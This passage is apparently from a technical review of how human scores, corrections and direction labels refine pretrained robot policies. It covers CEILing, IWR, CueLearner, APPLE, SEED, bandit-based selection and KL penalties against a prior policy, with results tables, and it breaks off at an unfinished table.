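When a policy strongly favours one action, the trainer has few chances to praise a rare one, and criticising the favoured action does little to promote the rare one. Suppose a cloned policy goes left with probability 0.90, straight on with 0.09 and right with 0.01, and the trainer wants it to go right. Under COACH with a step size of 0.5, a "bad" for going left raises the preference for going straight on by 0.045 and for going right by only 0.005. Because the update favours the likelier alternative, the trainer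 may have to criticise going straight on as well.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, show that the problem can be worse than slow learning. In a task with a short list of states and actions, behaviour cloning gives each action the share it had in the demonstrations:

π(a | s) = T(s, a) / T(s)

Here T(s) is the number of times the demonstrations visit state s, and T(s, a) is the number of those visits in which the demonstrator takes action a. If two demonstrations pass through a state and both go left, every other action gets probability zero. In some tasks, when demonstrations are scarce, cloning provably has at least a 50% chance of leaving out an action the robot needs. However long the robot then practises with that policy, it never tries the missing action and so can't learn its value.

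Their remedy is to treat the demonstrations as limited evidence about what the demonstrator might do:

π(a | s) = (T(s, a) + 1) / (T(s) + A)

where A is the number of possible actions. With four actions and two visits, each untried action now gets 1/6. After 96 visits that all went left, each gets only 1/100. The policy therefore stays open-minded where demonstrations are few and sticks to them where they are plentiful. To protect initial performance, the theoretical version follows this formula only part of the time and plain cloning otherwise. In attempts of 20 steps that part is about one in 20, so an untried action with 1/6 ends up with roughly 1/120.

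For real robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues train many networks on different resamplings of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions disagree in each state. They add noise to the demonstrated actions in proportion to this disagreement, then train a diffusion policy on the noisy actions.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, this wider policy started out about as successful as a cloned one (24% against 22%). Both then made 2,000 practice attempts per task, with a reward only for success. A Q function learned from these attempts picked the best of several actions that each policy proposed. The wider policy reached 63% success and the cloned one 36%. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere gave 48%. The success rate before refinement was therefore a poor guide to how much a policy could improve.

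A real robot arm trained on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then practiced the task 100 times. With practice, the cloned policy improved from 3 successes in 20 to 5, and the wider policy improved from 7 to 13. On a second task, picking up a banana, the cloned policy improved from 2 successes to 10, and the wider policy from 4 to 16.

These rewards marked whether each whole attempt succeeded, rather than scoring the robot live. On a simulated lifting task, practising with the cloned policy and then using the wider one to propose actions gave 83% success, while swapping their roles gave 29%, so the benefit didn't come mainly from trying more things during practice. A Q function can estimate the value of an action the robot has only proposed, but a live trainer has to see the robot make the movement before they can praise it.

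## Is approval enough, or must people also correct the robot?

A trainer who can take the controls doesn't have to wait for the robot to make a good movement. CEILing, the system that taught an arm to pull out a plug, accepts both scores and corrections. Chisari and colleagues compared it with versions that leave out one or the other, all starting from a policy cloned from ten demonstrations. Scores alone improved that policy a little, and using corrections as well improved it a lot.

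### How CEILing learns

CEILing runs two loops at once. In one, the robot acts and stores each step in a replay buffer with a label, q. In the other, the computer keeps drawing batches from the buffer and updating the policy, so the person never waits for training to finish. The label depends on what the person did:

- **Approved steps** get q = 1, which is the default.
- **Rejected steps** get q = 0.
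- **Corrected steps** get q = α, the number of uncorrected steps in the buffer divided by the number of corrected ones. With 900 uncorrected and 100 corrected steps, α is 9, and the two groups carry equal weight.

The loss for a step is

L(s, a) = −q × log π(a | s)

The policy is a normal distribution centred on the network's output f(s), with a fixed spread σ of 1 millimetre for movements and 0.25 degrees for rotations. In one dimension, and leaving out a constant, the loss becomes

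q × (a − f(s))² / (2σ²)

This is behaviour cloning with a weight on every step. Suppose the arm moves 2 millimetres to the left when it should have moved 2 millimetres to the right. If the person rejects the step, q is 0, so the loss and its gradient are 0 and the step has no effect on the policy. If the person instead steers the arm 2 millimetres to the right, the recorded action differs from the network's output by 4 millimetres, and the gradient pulls the output towards the correction.

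Approval has a weaker effect than the formula suggests. When nobody is steering, the robot carries out exactly the movement f(s), so the error on a newly approved step is zero. The step affects training only after training on other steps has shifted the network's output, and it then moves the output back toward the approved movement. Approval therefore preserves what the policy already does, and rejection only keeps bad examples out of the data.

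COACH goes further and makes a criticised action less likely. Setting q to −1 in CEILing's loss wouldn't do this safely, because training could then reduce the loss without limit by moving the output ever further from the criticised action, in any direction.

Copying approved steps can still raise the success rate. Rejection sampling applies the same idea to large policies. If a cloned policy reaches a button from some starting positions and misses it from others, training on the good approaches can make them more reliable and may help from nearby positions. But no approved step shows the robot what to do from a position where it always misses.

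### Approval alone in simulation

Twelve people aged 24 to 32 practised steering a simulated arm for five minutes and then trained it on four tasks. Besides CEILing and approval alone, they used two methods that learn from corrections. HG-DAgger stores only the steps in which the person is steering. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) also stores the robot's own steps and gives the corrected ones extra weight, but the person can't reject anything. Each session lasted 100 episodes, followed by 100 test episodes without help. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations:

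| Training | Close microwave | Push button | Lift saucepan lid | Unplug charger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten demonstrations | 78 ± 5 | 25 ± 22 | 28 ± 25 | 20 ± 8 | 38 |
| Approval only | 81 ± 9 | 41 ± 9 | 42 ± 41 | 32 ± 16 | 49 |
| HG-DAgger | 74 ± 18 | 80 ± 15 | 71 ± 13 | 66 ± 18 | 73 |
| IWR | 88 ± 8 | 92 ± 6 | 80 ± 12 | 81 ± 12 | 85 |
| CEILing | 92 ± 6 | 94 ± 5 | 91 ± 10 | 90 ± 11 | 92 |
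| 100 demonstrations | 88 ± 3 | 80 ± 13 | 56 ± 41 | 74 ± 31 | 75 |

Approval alone gained 11 points on average, but the results varied so much that this gain is uncertain. On the lid task, a standard deviation of 41 points means some sessions produced a nearly useless policy and others a good one. On every task, the gain over the starting policy is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. There were also few sessions, and the published description lists three people per task in one sentence and five in the next.

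CEILing's advantage over approval alone is much clearer, at around 50 points or more on three of the tasks. Its sessions were also shorter, lasting 16 to 21 minutes, compared with 22 to 29 for approval alone.

Chisari and colleagues blame badly timed presses combined with poor robot actions. When a person presses "bad" late, the faulty steps before the press stay in the buffer labelled as good. Unlike COACH, the published algorithm doesn't shift the press back in time. People using CEILing can press late too, but their corrections count several times as much as the mislabelled steps.

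Timing is probably only part of the explanation. *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Werner, Chu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the four tasks with a software teacher, which has no reaction delay. Before training, a language model wrote a program for each task. At every step, the teacher compared the direction of the robot's intended movement with that of the program's. If the two differed by less than 20 degrees, the teacher approved the robot's movement. Otherwise, it substituted the program's.

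With approval alone, the policy stayed close to the 50% average it had reached from ten demonstrations, no matter how long it trained. Without those demonstrations, it never completed a task. However, Werner and colleagues report that approval alone gave the same results as a threshold of 180 degrees, at which the software approves everything. The experiment therefore shows that a policy learns little when every step is approved, but it is a weaker test of a teacher who approves only the good steps.

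Neither study compared approval with TAMER or COACH. The poor results apply to methods that copy approved steps and ignore the rest. A method that learns from criticism might do better.

### What scores add to corrections

Adding corrections to approval raised average success in the twelve-person study from 49% to 92%. Adding scores to corrections helped less, raising it from 73% to 92%. Most of the gain from HG-DAgger's 73% to IWR's 85% came from keeping the robot's uncorrected steps. Letting people reject some of those steps raised the average from 85% to 92%.

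Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed HG-DAgger for a car that had to weave between parked vehicles. Its predecessor, DAgger, chose at random at each moment whether the human or the policy would drive, and drivers without continuous control may feel a lag and overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the person takes over when the car seems unsafe and keeps control until it is safe again. Starting from the same cloned policy, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, with fewer collisions in simulation. It does not train on the robot's own steps, even when they are good.

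Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that discarding these steps lets the policy change too much between rounds. It then makes new mistakes in places the corrections don't cover. Their method, IWR, draws half of each training batch from corrected steps and half from the rest. They tested it in simulation on policies cloned from 30 demonstrations:

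| Task | Starting policy | HG-DAgger | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread a rod through a ring | 58% | 75% | 87% |
| Load a coffee machine | 52% | 70% | 88% |

On the threading task, a version of IWR that kept all the steps but sampled them evenly reached only 75%, so the extra weight on corrections mattered. IWR also reached 87% when trained on data collected with HG-DAgger. Its advantage therefore came from how it used the data, not from better corrections.

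IWR treats a lack of correction as approval, which is risky when the robot's uncorrected behaviour is poor. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, trained with uncorrected steps in simulation but found that these steps made the policies worse on a real arm. They replaced the steps with the original demonstrations.

CEILing lets the person throw out only the bad steps. In the twelve-person study, the improvement over IWR was largest on the tasks where people rejected most:

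| Task | Steps rejected | Gain over IWR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Push button | 1% | 2 |
| Close microwave | 2% | 4 |
| Unplug charger | 5% | 9 |
| Lift saucepan lid | 7% | 11 |

Four tasks are too few to establish a relationship, but the pattern is what one would expect if rejection were responsible.

Less skilled trainers benefited most from being able to reject behaviour. They also rejected it more often, because their robots made more mistakes that the trainers couldn't fix. Sometimes the robot had pushed an object off the table, and nothing it did afterwards was worth copying. At other times, pressing against the microwave door or the lid had twisted the gripper into a position that was hard to steer it out of. People could also reject behaviour when they were tired or had lost concentration. All twelve said that rejection helped when they couldn't correct the robot.

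Approval may also let a robot surpass its teacher. In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, the programs succeeded 89% of the time when they controlled the arm. A policy trained only on their corrections did about as well, while one trained on both corrections and approval reached 93%. The researchers suggest that approval allows the robot's own variations, some of which work better than the teacher's movements.

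### Results on the real arm

Chisari and colleagues did not run the approval-only policy on the real arm, because they judged it too poor and unsafe to evaluate. They left out the ten-demonstration policy for the same reason. CEILing and the two correction methods each trained for 100 episodes, including the time needed to reset the objects:

| Training | Reach | Push box | Pick up cube | Pull plug | Minutes per task |
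|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations | 96% | 60% | 28% | 58% | not reported |
| HG-DAgger | 72% | 72% | 90% | 74% | 33–39 |
| IWR | 90% | 78% | 86% | 78% | 33–39 |
| CEILing | 98% | 78% | 98% | 80% | 18–41 |

With CEILing, the person steered during 3% to 16% of the steps and rejected 1% or 2%. Each success rate comes from 50 test attempts, with no measure of variation between training sessions. CEILing tied with IWR on the box and led by only one successful attempt on the plug, so its advantage over IWR is less certain here than in simulation. Both correction methods clearly beat training on 100 demonstrations on the cube and the plug.

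### Learning from what the person rejected

CEILing ignores rejected steps, but a correction can make them useful by showing what the robot should have done instead. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, 2026) give the operator a headset that displays the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot follows it. The policy keeps predicting movements during the takeover, and the system pairs each rejected prediction with the movements the robot actually made from the same position. Training then favours the corrected movements over the rejected ones.

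Given the same corrections, a real arm succeeded at folding a towel 68% of the time with this method, compared with 40% when it only copied the corrections. For putting a carrot in a pot, the rates were 52% and 28%. The method made little difference on a drawer task and none on picking up a banana. When Jiang and colleagues mixed in corrections that operators had made without the headset, its success rate fell to between 0% and 20%, while plain copying reached 36% to 60%. Training on rejected behaviour can therefore help, but it is more fragile than copying corrections alone.

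The method in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needs no matching pairs. It marks the ten steps before each human takeover as undesirable and makes those actions less likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. With a pretrained vision-language-action model, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 48%, while two methods that only copied actions ended slightly below the starting policy. On a real insertion task, successes rose from 13 to 17 out of 20 attempts.

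### CueLearner: saying which way to change

A person can also say in which direction an action should change, without showing the right action. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, use answers such as "more to the left" to train a separate network, φ, and leave the pretrained policy unchanged. Each label h is a direction of length 1, or zero if the action is already right. The network learns to predict a small step in that direction by minimising the average of

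‖φ(s, a) − ε × h‖²

where ε sets the size of the step. The robot takes the policy's action and adjusts it repeatedly:

a ← a + φ(s, a)

The adjustments stop when they become very small or reach a set number. With ε at 2 degrees, a robot whose heading is 10 degrees too far to the right needs about five adjustments. The designer can also limit the total change. Because the adjusted actions may differ from those in the original labels, the system collects new labels for them and retrains the network.

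Schiavi and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had already learned to walk to a goal without hitting obstacles. When they rotated its distance sensor's readings by 15 degrees, success fell from 93% to 72%. About 500 direction labels raised success to 82% and reduced collisions from 24% to 15%.

The method also taught the robot to pass obstacles on a preferred side. The original policy passed on the left and right equally often. After about 500 labels, the robot chose the preferred side 96% of the time, and its success rate rose from 80% to 83%.

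The method failed when the policy needed larger changes. In a new environment with doorways and narrow corridors, the original policy succeeded 68% of the time. Allowing adjustments of up to 60 degrees lowered this to 65%. Allowing up to 180 degrees lowered it to 61% and raised collisions from 4% to 21%. When a path planner supplied the adjustments instead of the network, the success rate reached 93% with the wider limit, so good adjustments existed but the network hadn't learned them.

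A robot learning from scratch also needed five times as many good/bad scores as direction labels in a billiards game, and almost ten times as many in navigation. However, software supplied the labels in these comparisons and in the adaptation tests. The researchers gave labels themselves only in a final experiment, in which they collected 500 in under 40 minutes to train a new navigation policy. The billiards and navigation tasks also involved choosing a single angle, so each label only had to be "clockwise", "anticlockwise" or "fine". Giving a direction for a seven-dimensional arm movement would be harder.

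### When scoring is the better choice

Scores remain useful when a person can judge a task but can't perform it. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) taught a simulated agent to do a backflip from one video, without anyone having to steer it through the movement. The paper used human feedback to train a network to rate how well the agent's movements matched the video, and used that rating as the reward for reinforcement learning. This use of scores also avoids the main limit of copying approved steps, because the agent can try new movements and have them rated.

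Corrections can make a policy worse if the person steers the robot badly. Smith and colleagues asked 14 novices to correct a real robot arm, some as it put a can in a cupboard and others as it scooped almonds into a bag. On the almond task, training on corrections made with full control of the arm reduced the policy's success rate to 0%. Training on corrections that blended each novice's commands with the policy's own improved it instead. The researchers didn't test whether scores from the same people would have worked better, but a person who scores badly at least doesn't add clumsy movements to the data.

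Even a competent correction may not be the best movement to copy. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compared two ways of adjusting a robot policy on three tasks, with 12 attempts per task. Copying people's corrections led to 3, 5 and 3 successes. The other method used the corrections only to narrow down the possible adjustments and a task reward to choose among them, which led to 12, 7 and 8 successes. Where code can't supply such a reward, a person could do so by marking whether each attempt succeeded.

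People also have little to correct when the pretrained policy is already good. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) acknowledges that its correction-based method depends on the robot's errors and may do little for a robot that performs well from the start. It suggests adding scores to reinforce successful behaviour.

A robot that chooses among known skills makes it easier to avoid the danger of running a poor policy on real hardware. In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023), the trainer sees a picture of the workspace marked with the robot's next skill and its target, such as picking up a broom at a certain point. Early in training, the trainer scores these proposals as good or bad while the robot stays still. The robot starts carrying them out only once the trainer trusts its choices.

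## What can feedback do when the trained skills stay fixed?

In a robot that chooses among known skills or settings, feedback can train just the *selector*, the part that decides which one to use next, and leave the rest unchanged. (Residual policies and noise steering also leave a pretrained policy unchanged, but they alter its movements instead of choosing among finished ones.)

This design leaves far fewer decisions to score. Suppose a robot arm makes a hot dog in six steps, from picking up the skillet to putting the sausage in the bun, and uses one of five skills at each step. The selector makes six decisions per attempt, whereas a policy that sends motor commands twenty times a second for a minute makes 1,200. Trying every skill once at each step takes only 30 scores. A person scoring motor commands at two scores a second would give that many in 15 seconds. Timing also matters less,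 because each skill lasts several seconds, so a score given half a second late usually still applies to the right skill. A mistaken score can make the robot choose the wrong skill, but it can't make the robot worse at grasping.

Real selectors need more than 30 scores because most skills have parameters, such as where to grasp, and the robot never meets exactly the same situation twice.

Some evidence suggests that a whole skill is a good unit for feedback. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write and revise robot programs) reports on how their programs had run. The first programs succeeded 3% of the time on five simulated tasks. After revisions, success reached 25% with one report per attempt, 36% with a report on every motion and 52% with a report on every skill.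 On a tool-hanging task, the agent with one report per attempt kept rewriting the final reach, although it had gone wrong earlier, by misjudging where the tool's ring was. However, one report per attempt worked best for packing syringes. The reports contained much more than a number, so the result may not fully apply to human scores.

### APPLE: scoring a planner's settings

In APPLE, Wang and colleagues used scores to choose the settings of a classical navigation planner called DWA. The planner considers many possible speeds and turns, predicts where each would take the robot, and picks the best according to its distance from obstacles, its deviation from the planned path and its progress. Eight settings control this process, and no single combination suits every place. Three of the settings show how much the combinations in APPLE's library differ:

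| Setting | Default | Good in tight spaces | Good in open spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed (metres per second) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.91 |
| Number of turning speeds considered | 20 | 44 | 47 |
| Margin around obstacles (metres) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The library came from earlier human corrections. In *APPL*, one of the researchers followed a wheeled robot through an obstacle course and took over four times, twice because it had failed to find a way forward and twice because it was driving too slowly or roughly. For each correction, an optimiser spent less than an hour searching for settings that would make the planner drive as the person had. A system called APPLI then used the settings from the correction most similar to the current situation, or the default settings if none was similar enough.

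APPLE can use the same library, but it chooses settings by the score the person is predicted to give. In the discrete version, a network takes 720 laser distances and the direction to the goal, and predicts a score for each combination in the library. As in TAMER, the robot uses the combination with the highest predicted score and relies on the person to consider later consequences when scoring.

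The continuous version needs no library. A second network, π, outputs all eight settings directly, within fixed ranges, and training minimises the average of

−F(x, θ) + α × log π(θ | x)

where x is the situation, θ the settings and F the predicted score. The first term favours settings that the person is likely to approve of, and the second is entropy regularisation, as in Deep COACH.

Wang and colleagues first tested both versions in simulation with a scripted teacher that scored the robot by its speed toward the goal. They trained on 250 obstacle courses and tested on 50 others. Both versions crossed the courses faster than the default settings and APPLI. The discrete version did slightly worse than APPLR, which learns the settings from a task reward. With continuous scores, the continuous version significantly beat APPLR on 29% of the test courses. Three levels of feedback worked significantly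 better than two for both versions, but finer scores added little, except when the continuous version received continuous scores.

The training used 2.5 million scores. At the teacher's rate of one per second, a person would need 29 days without a break to give that many. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how fast APPLE learns from people.

On the real robot, one of the researchers trained the discrete version for about 30 minutes, over ten runs of a course. The system recorded a score twice a second and counted it as good unless the researcher pressed a button for bad, so the session produced at most 3,600 scores. The library contained the default settings and the four learned combinations. The table gives the average time in seconds to cross each course, over five runs:

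| Course | Default settings | APPLI | APPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for training | 143.1 ± 20.0 | 79.8 ± 8.1 | 75.2 ± 4.1 |
| New | 150.5 ± 24.0 | 86.4 ± 1.1 | 83.9 ± 4.6 |

APPLE roughly halved the default time, but most of that gain came from APPLI, before anyone gave a score. On the training course, APPLI saved 63 seconds over the default and APPLE saved another 5, a difference that *APPL* describes as not statistically significant.

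A later experiment in *APPL* gives better evidence that the scores themselves help. The robot had learned from a demonstration and from corrections on earlier courses, but it still drove poorly through a new field of obstacles. A person scored its driving there, and APPLE used the scores to improve the robot's existing selector. The average time fell from 88.8 to 76.4 seconds (p = 0.0003), compared with 109.2 seconds for the default settings. This is close to the central case of refining pretrained behaviour with live human scores on a real robot. The test was small, though, with five runs per method on the same course where the person had given the scores.

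### SEED: scoring a skill before the arm moves

In APPLE, the trainer has to watch the robot drive badly before pressing the button. In SEED, the system from *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, the trainer scores proposed skills before the arm executes them, and the arm skips the rejected ones. The trainer can do this because a skill like "pick up the object at this point" is easy to understand, whereas a single motor command means little to a person.

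SEED's five skills are reaching, picking, placing, pushing and opening the gripper. Engineers wrote the controllers for them by hand, so the robot starts with working movements but hasn't learned when to use them. One network picks the skill, and another picks its parameters, such as the coordinates of a grasp or the direction and length of a push. A third network learns to predict the person's score for each combination of skill and parameters, and the first two learn to choose combinations with high predicted scores.

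Early on, nearly all proposals are bad, so SEED draws equal numbers of good and bad examples for each training batch when it can. In the real-robot experiments, it also subtracts a penalty of 0.1 when the chosen point isn't near any object relevant to the task.

The simulated experiments used a scripted teacher. SEED learned to stack two blocks in about 800,000 motor-level steps. A skill typically takes around 100 such steps, so SEED made about 8,000 choices. It presumably needed that many because the selector also had to learn where to pick and place. MAPLE-aff, which uses similar skills but learns from a task reward and a bonus for acting near the right objects, needed about four million steps in its original study. SEED also did much better than TAMER, although TAMER's teacher compared its movements with those of a fully trained policy.

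People gave the scores on a real arm. For each of three tasks, one person trained the robot twice, using a keyboard:

- **Sweeping:** pick up a broom and sweep a toy into a dustpan.
- **Collecting a toy:** put a toy in a drawer and push the drawer shut.
- **Making a hot dog:** put a skillet on a stove, put a sausage in the skillet, then move the sausage to a bun.

SEED learned all three tasks. With the same number of human scores, TAMER completed none, since its trainer had to score individual motor commands. The researchers counted successes during training and didn't measure a final success rate, so the experiment is better evidence of fast learning than of reliable performance. The second training session went much better than the first, which the researchers attributed to the trainers learning to give better feedback.

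The researchers tried MAPLE-aff on only the first part of the hot-dog task, picking up the skillet. Within 250 choices, MAPLE-aff succeeded once and SEED nine times on average. Training with SEED was also around ten times faster, partly because the arm didn't have to act out the rejected proposals.

They also recorded safety violations, meaning damage to the robot or an object, or a mishap that ruined the attempt and required someone to reset the scene. The table shows violations as a percentage of decisions:

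| Task | TAMER | MAPLE-aff | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 0.25% | 8.50% | 1.11% |
| Collecting a toy | 0.26% | 1.19% | 0.40% |
| Making a hot dog | 0.49% | 3.54% | 0.51% |

TAMER looks safest only because its decisions are so short. It makes about 100 decisions in the time SEED takes to carry out one skill, so a violation rate of 0.25% amounts to one violation in the time SEED takes to carry out four skills. MAPLE-aff's rate was three to eight times SEED's. SEED's step count includes rejected proposals, during which the arm can't do any damage, so its violations per executed skill may be higher than the rate in the table. The preview marks a point on a picture, which shows that the robot is about to grasp the wrong end of a broom but not that a well-aimed grasp will slip.

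### Choosing among a few fixed policies

A robot with only a few complete policies to choose from can treat the choice as a *bandit* problem. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards, balancing use of the best one so far against learning more about the others. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained several walking policies in simulation, ranging from bold to cautious. On unfamiliar terrain, a real four-legged robot tried each policy in turn, then favoured the one with the highest average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. It found the best policy within two minutes. The reward came from the robot's own sensors, but the algorithm needs only one number per attempt, so a person could supply it instead.

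Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, used human judgements for a similar choice in a Japanese shopping mall. For 12 days, a 28-centimetre robot gave directions and chatted with visitors. It could speak slowly, normally or fast, and give either concise or detailed answers, which made six speech policies. The researchers compared three definitions of success:

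- **High rating:** the visitor rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet. Ratings in earlier studies had been so generous that counting a 5 would have made most conversations successes.
- **Proper ending:** the conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks.
- **Two turns:** the visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

For the last two, three of the researchers watched by camera and pressed "Success" or "Failure", and the majority decided.

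The robot used *Thompson sampling* to choose a policy for each visitor. If a policy has s successes and f failures, its success rate is uncertain, and the algorithm describes that uncertainty with the distribution

Beta(s + 1, f + 1)

It draws one random value from each policy's distribution and uses the policy with the highest value. A policy with few trials has a wide distribution, so it still wins some of the draws. The plan was to try each policy five times and then let the algorithm choose for another 450 conversations, separately for each definition of success. The table shows how often the robot used each policy and how often it succeeded:

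| Speech policy | High rating | Proper ending | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 44 uses, 41% | 96 uses, 33% | 198 uses, 60% |
| Slow, detailed | 39 uses, 49% | 9 uses, 0% | 8 uses, 25% |
| Normal, concise | 98 uses, 63% | 148 uses, 39% | 99 uses, 56% |
| Normal, detailed | 240 uses, 61% | 105 uses, 36% | 18 uses, 50% |
| Fast, concise | 16 uses, 38% | 114 uses, 39% | 27 uses, 44% |
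| Fast, detailed | 43 uses, 56% | 8 uses, 0% | 117 uses, 60% |

Rewarding high ratings led the robot to speak at normal speed. Rewarding proper endings made it avoid slow or fast detailed answers, and rewarding longer conversations made it favour slow concise answers and fast detailed ones. Song and colleagues conclude that the definition of success determines which policy the robot learns.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. Each definition had only one learning run, and several of the leading policies were nearly tied. The researchers also ran 450 conversations in which the robot chose its policy at random. By their counts, random choice succeeded about as often overall as the learned selectors: 58% against 57% for high ratings, 37% against 36% for proper endings, and 58% against 57% for two turns. They consider the comparison unfair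 because the random conversations took place mainly on holidays, when the visitors were different. Even so, the study doesn't show that learning improved the robot's performance.

Early bad luck may also have affected the robot's choices. When the aim was a proper ending, the fast detailed policy failed in all five of its initial trials, and the robot used it only three more times. In the random conversations, the same policy led to a proper ending 47% of the time. A policy with that success rate would fail five times in a row about 4% of the time. The different visitors could also explain the gap, but a selector that rarely retries a policy collects little data to tell the two explanations apart.

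The selector also had no information about the current visitor. People on their own gave lower ratings than groups, so several solitary visitors in a row could make a good policy look bad. APPLE avoids this problem by predicting a separate score for each situation.

### What a fixed library costs

A selector can't learn a movement that none of its skills can produce, whatever scores it receives. Unreliable skills also limit how well the robot can do. If a task takes six skills and each works 95% of the time, a robot that always chooses the right skill will still succeed only 74% of the time (0.95⁶), unless it can notice a failure and try again. If each skill works 90% of the time, that drops to 53%. The library can also limit learning. Wang and colleagues found that APPLE usually failed to learn if the library contained no reasonably good settings to begin with.

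APPLE's continuous version can choose settings outside the library, but it still depends on the planner. In *APPLV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced APPLE's small network with a pretrained vision-language model and trained it on simulated runs and a task reward, without human scores. They tested it with several planners on 300 new simulated courses. With DWA, the planner APPLE used, their best selector reached the goal 87.2% of the time. A newer planner called DDP reached it 89.5% of the time with only an expert's hand-written rules for choosing the settings, and 94.3% with the learned selector. On a real robot, the learned selector completed one run out of six with DWA and all six with DDP. Lu and colleagues explain that DWA relies on an obstacle map that small errors in the robot's estimated position can badly distort, and better settings couldn't make up for this.

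*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a robot system's success rate suffers when a learned skill stays fixed. The system, Robo-COP, uses a language model to write programs that call either a pretrained vision-language-action model or scripted movements, and it keeps notes on what worked. AI models, not people, judge the results. With the pretrained policy frozen, the system succeeded on 64.8% of new trials across ten simulated tasks. When it could also retrain the policy on its own successful skills, success rose to 73.8%. Most of the improvement came from better grasping, as failures from missed grasps or dropped objects fell from 68 to 40 in 500 trials. With the policy frozen, the system could learn to use a scripted grasp instead, but it couldn't improve the policy's own grasp.

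On three real tasks, average success rose from 38.3% to 50.0%, but all of the gain came from one task, where success rose from 35% to 70%. Changing the policy could also lower success. On the simulated tasks that the pretrained policy could already do alone, the frozen system succeeded 89.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% when the policy was changed. When the researchers forced an update on one real task and used it without checking it first, success fell from 40% to 20%.

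A third option is to add to the library. In another part of the study by Chen and colleagues, coding agents received skills written by experts and could change them or write new ones. Claude Opus 5 wrote 24% of its first programs as new code, and its success rate rose from 45% to 74% after two rounds of feedback. Four models that wrote 4% to 7% as new code began with success rates of 38% to 45% and ended with rates of 44% to 48%. The models also differed in other ways, so the new code may not explain the larger improvement. A selector that learns only from scores can't add to its library. If the trainer rejects every proposal because the right skill is missing, someone has to notice the gap and supply the skill.

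## Why can refinement damage a pretrained policy, and what prevents it?

The forced update in the Robo-COP study showed that further training can make a pretrained policy worse. This can happen even if every reward is correct. The cause may be an untrained value estimate, too few successful attempts, or training data that covers only one of the robot's tasks.

### How the damage happens

Many refinement methods push the policy towards the actions that a critic rates most highly, but the critic usually starts with random weights. Suppose a good grasp is worth 0.7, and a grasp two centimetres further left is worth 0.1. An untrained critic might rate them 0.02 and 0.05, and the policy would then shift left, away from the grasp that worked. Errors still matter after some training, because refinement favours the actions that the critic overrates most. Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*,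 warn that a policy can exploit such errors early in training and drift from what it learned from demonstrations.

COACH avoids the problem of an untrained critic by using the person's score instead. A method that fits a reward model to people's scores has the same problem until the reward model has been trained on enough scores.

A weak starting policy is a problem when the reward only marks success. If the robot succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts, the 97 failures all receive the same reward, so the critic has little information about which movements helped. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, describe how such a policy collects mostly failures and often collapses, losing even the successes it had. Feedback from a person who only marks each attempt as a success or failure would be just as uninformative. Live scores could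 help, since a person can praise a better approach even when the attempt then fails.

Narrow training can also overwrite other skills. The same weights produce all of a policy's behaviour, so an update that improves one task also changes how the robot performs others. If the new data contains only one task, training doesn't correct any harm to the others. The VLA in the toy-duck experiment partly lost its first skill this way when the system kept only recent data.

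### A penalty for leaving the prior

Researchers often call the policy before refinement the *prior*. The standard protection is a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from it. Consider a single state in which each action a has a reward r(a). The new policy π maximises

(sum over actions of π(a) × r(a)) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the prior, β sets the price of moving away from it, and the KL divergence is

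KL(π, π₀) = sum over actions of π(a) × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(a) must therefore have the same value, c, for every action:

r(a) − β × (log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + 1) = c

Solving this for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The new policy is the prior with each action weighted by the exponential of its reward. In a task with many steps, an estimate of long-term value takes the place of r.

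Suppose the prior goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and a person gives going right a score of 1 and going left a score of 0. With β at 1, the weight for going right is e, or about 2.72:

0.1 × 2.72 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.72) ≈ 0.23

With β at 0.25, the weight is e⁴, or about 54.6, and the probability of going right rises to 0.86. Going right becomes the robot's most likely action once β is below about 0.46.

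Now suppose the person pressed the wrong button, and left was the correct direction. The calculation is the same, so a β low enough for one press to correct a bad habit also lets one mistaken press ruin a good one. With β at 1, the robot makes the wrong movement 23% of the time instead of 10%, but with β at 0.25 it does so 86% of the time.

Policy shaping makes the same trade-off through C, the assumed probability that a label is correct. When there are two actions, one "right" label multiplies the odds of the approved action by C / (1 − C), while the penalty formula multiplies them by e^(1/β). Each β therefore corresponds to an assumption about how reliable the person is:

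| β | Probability of going right after one score of 1 | Equivalent reliability C |
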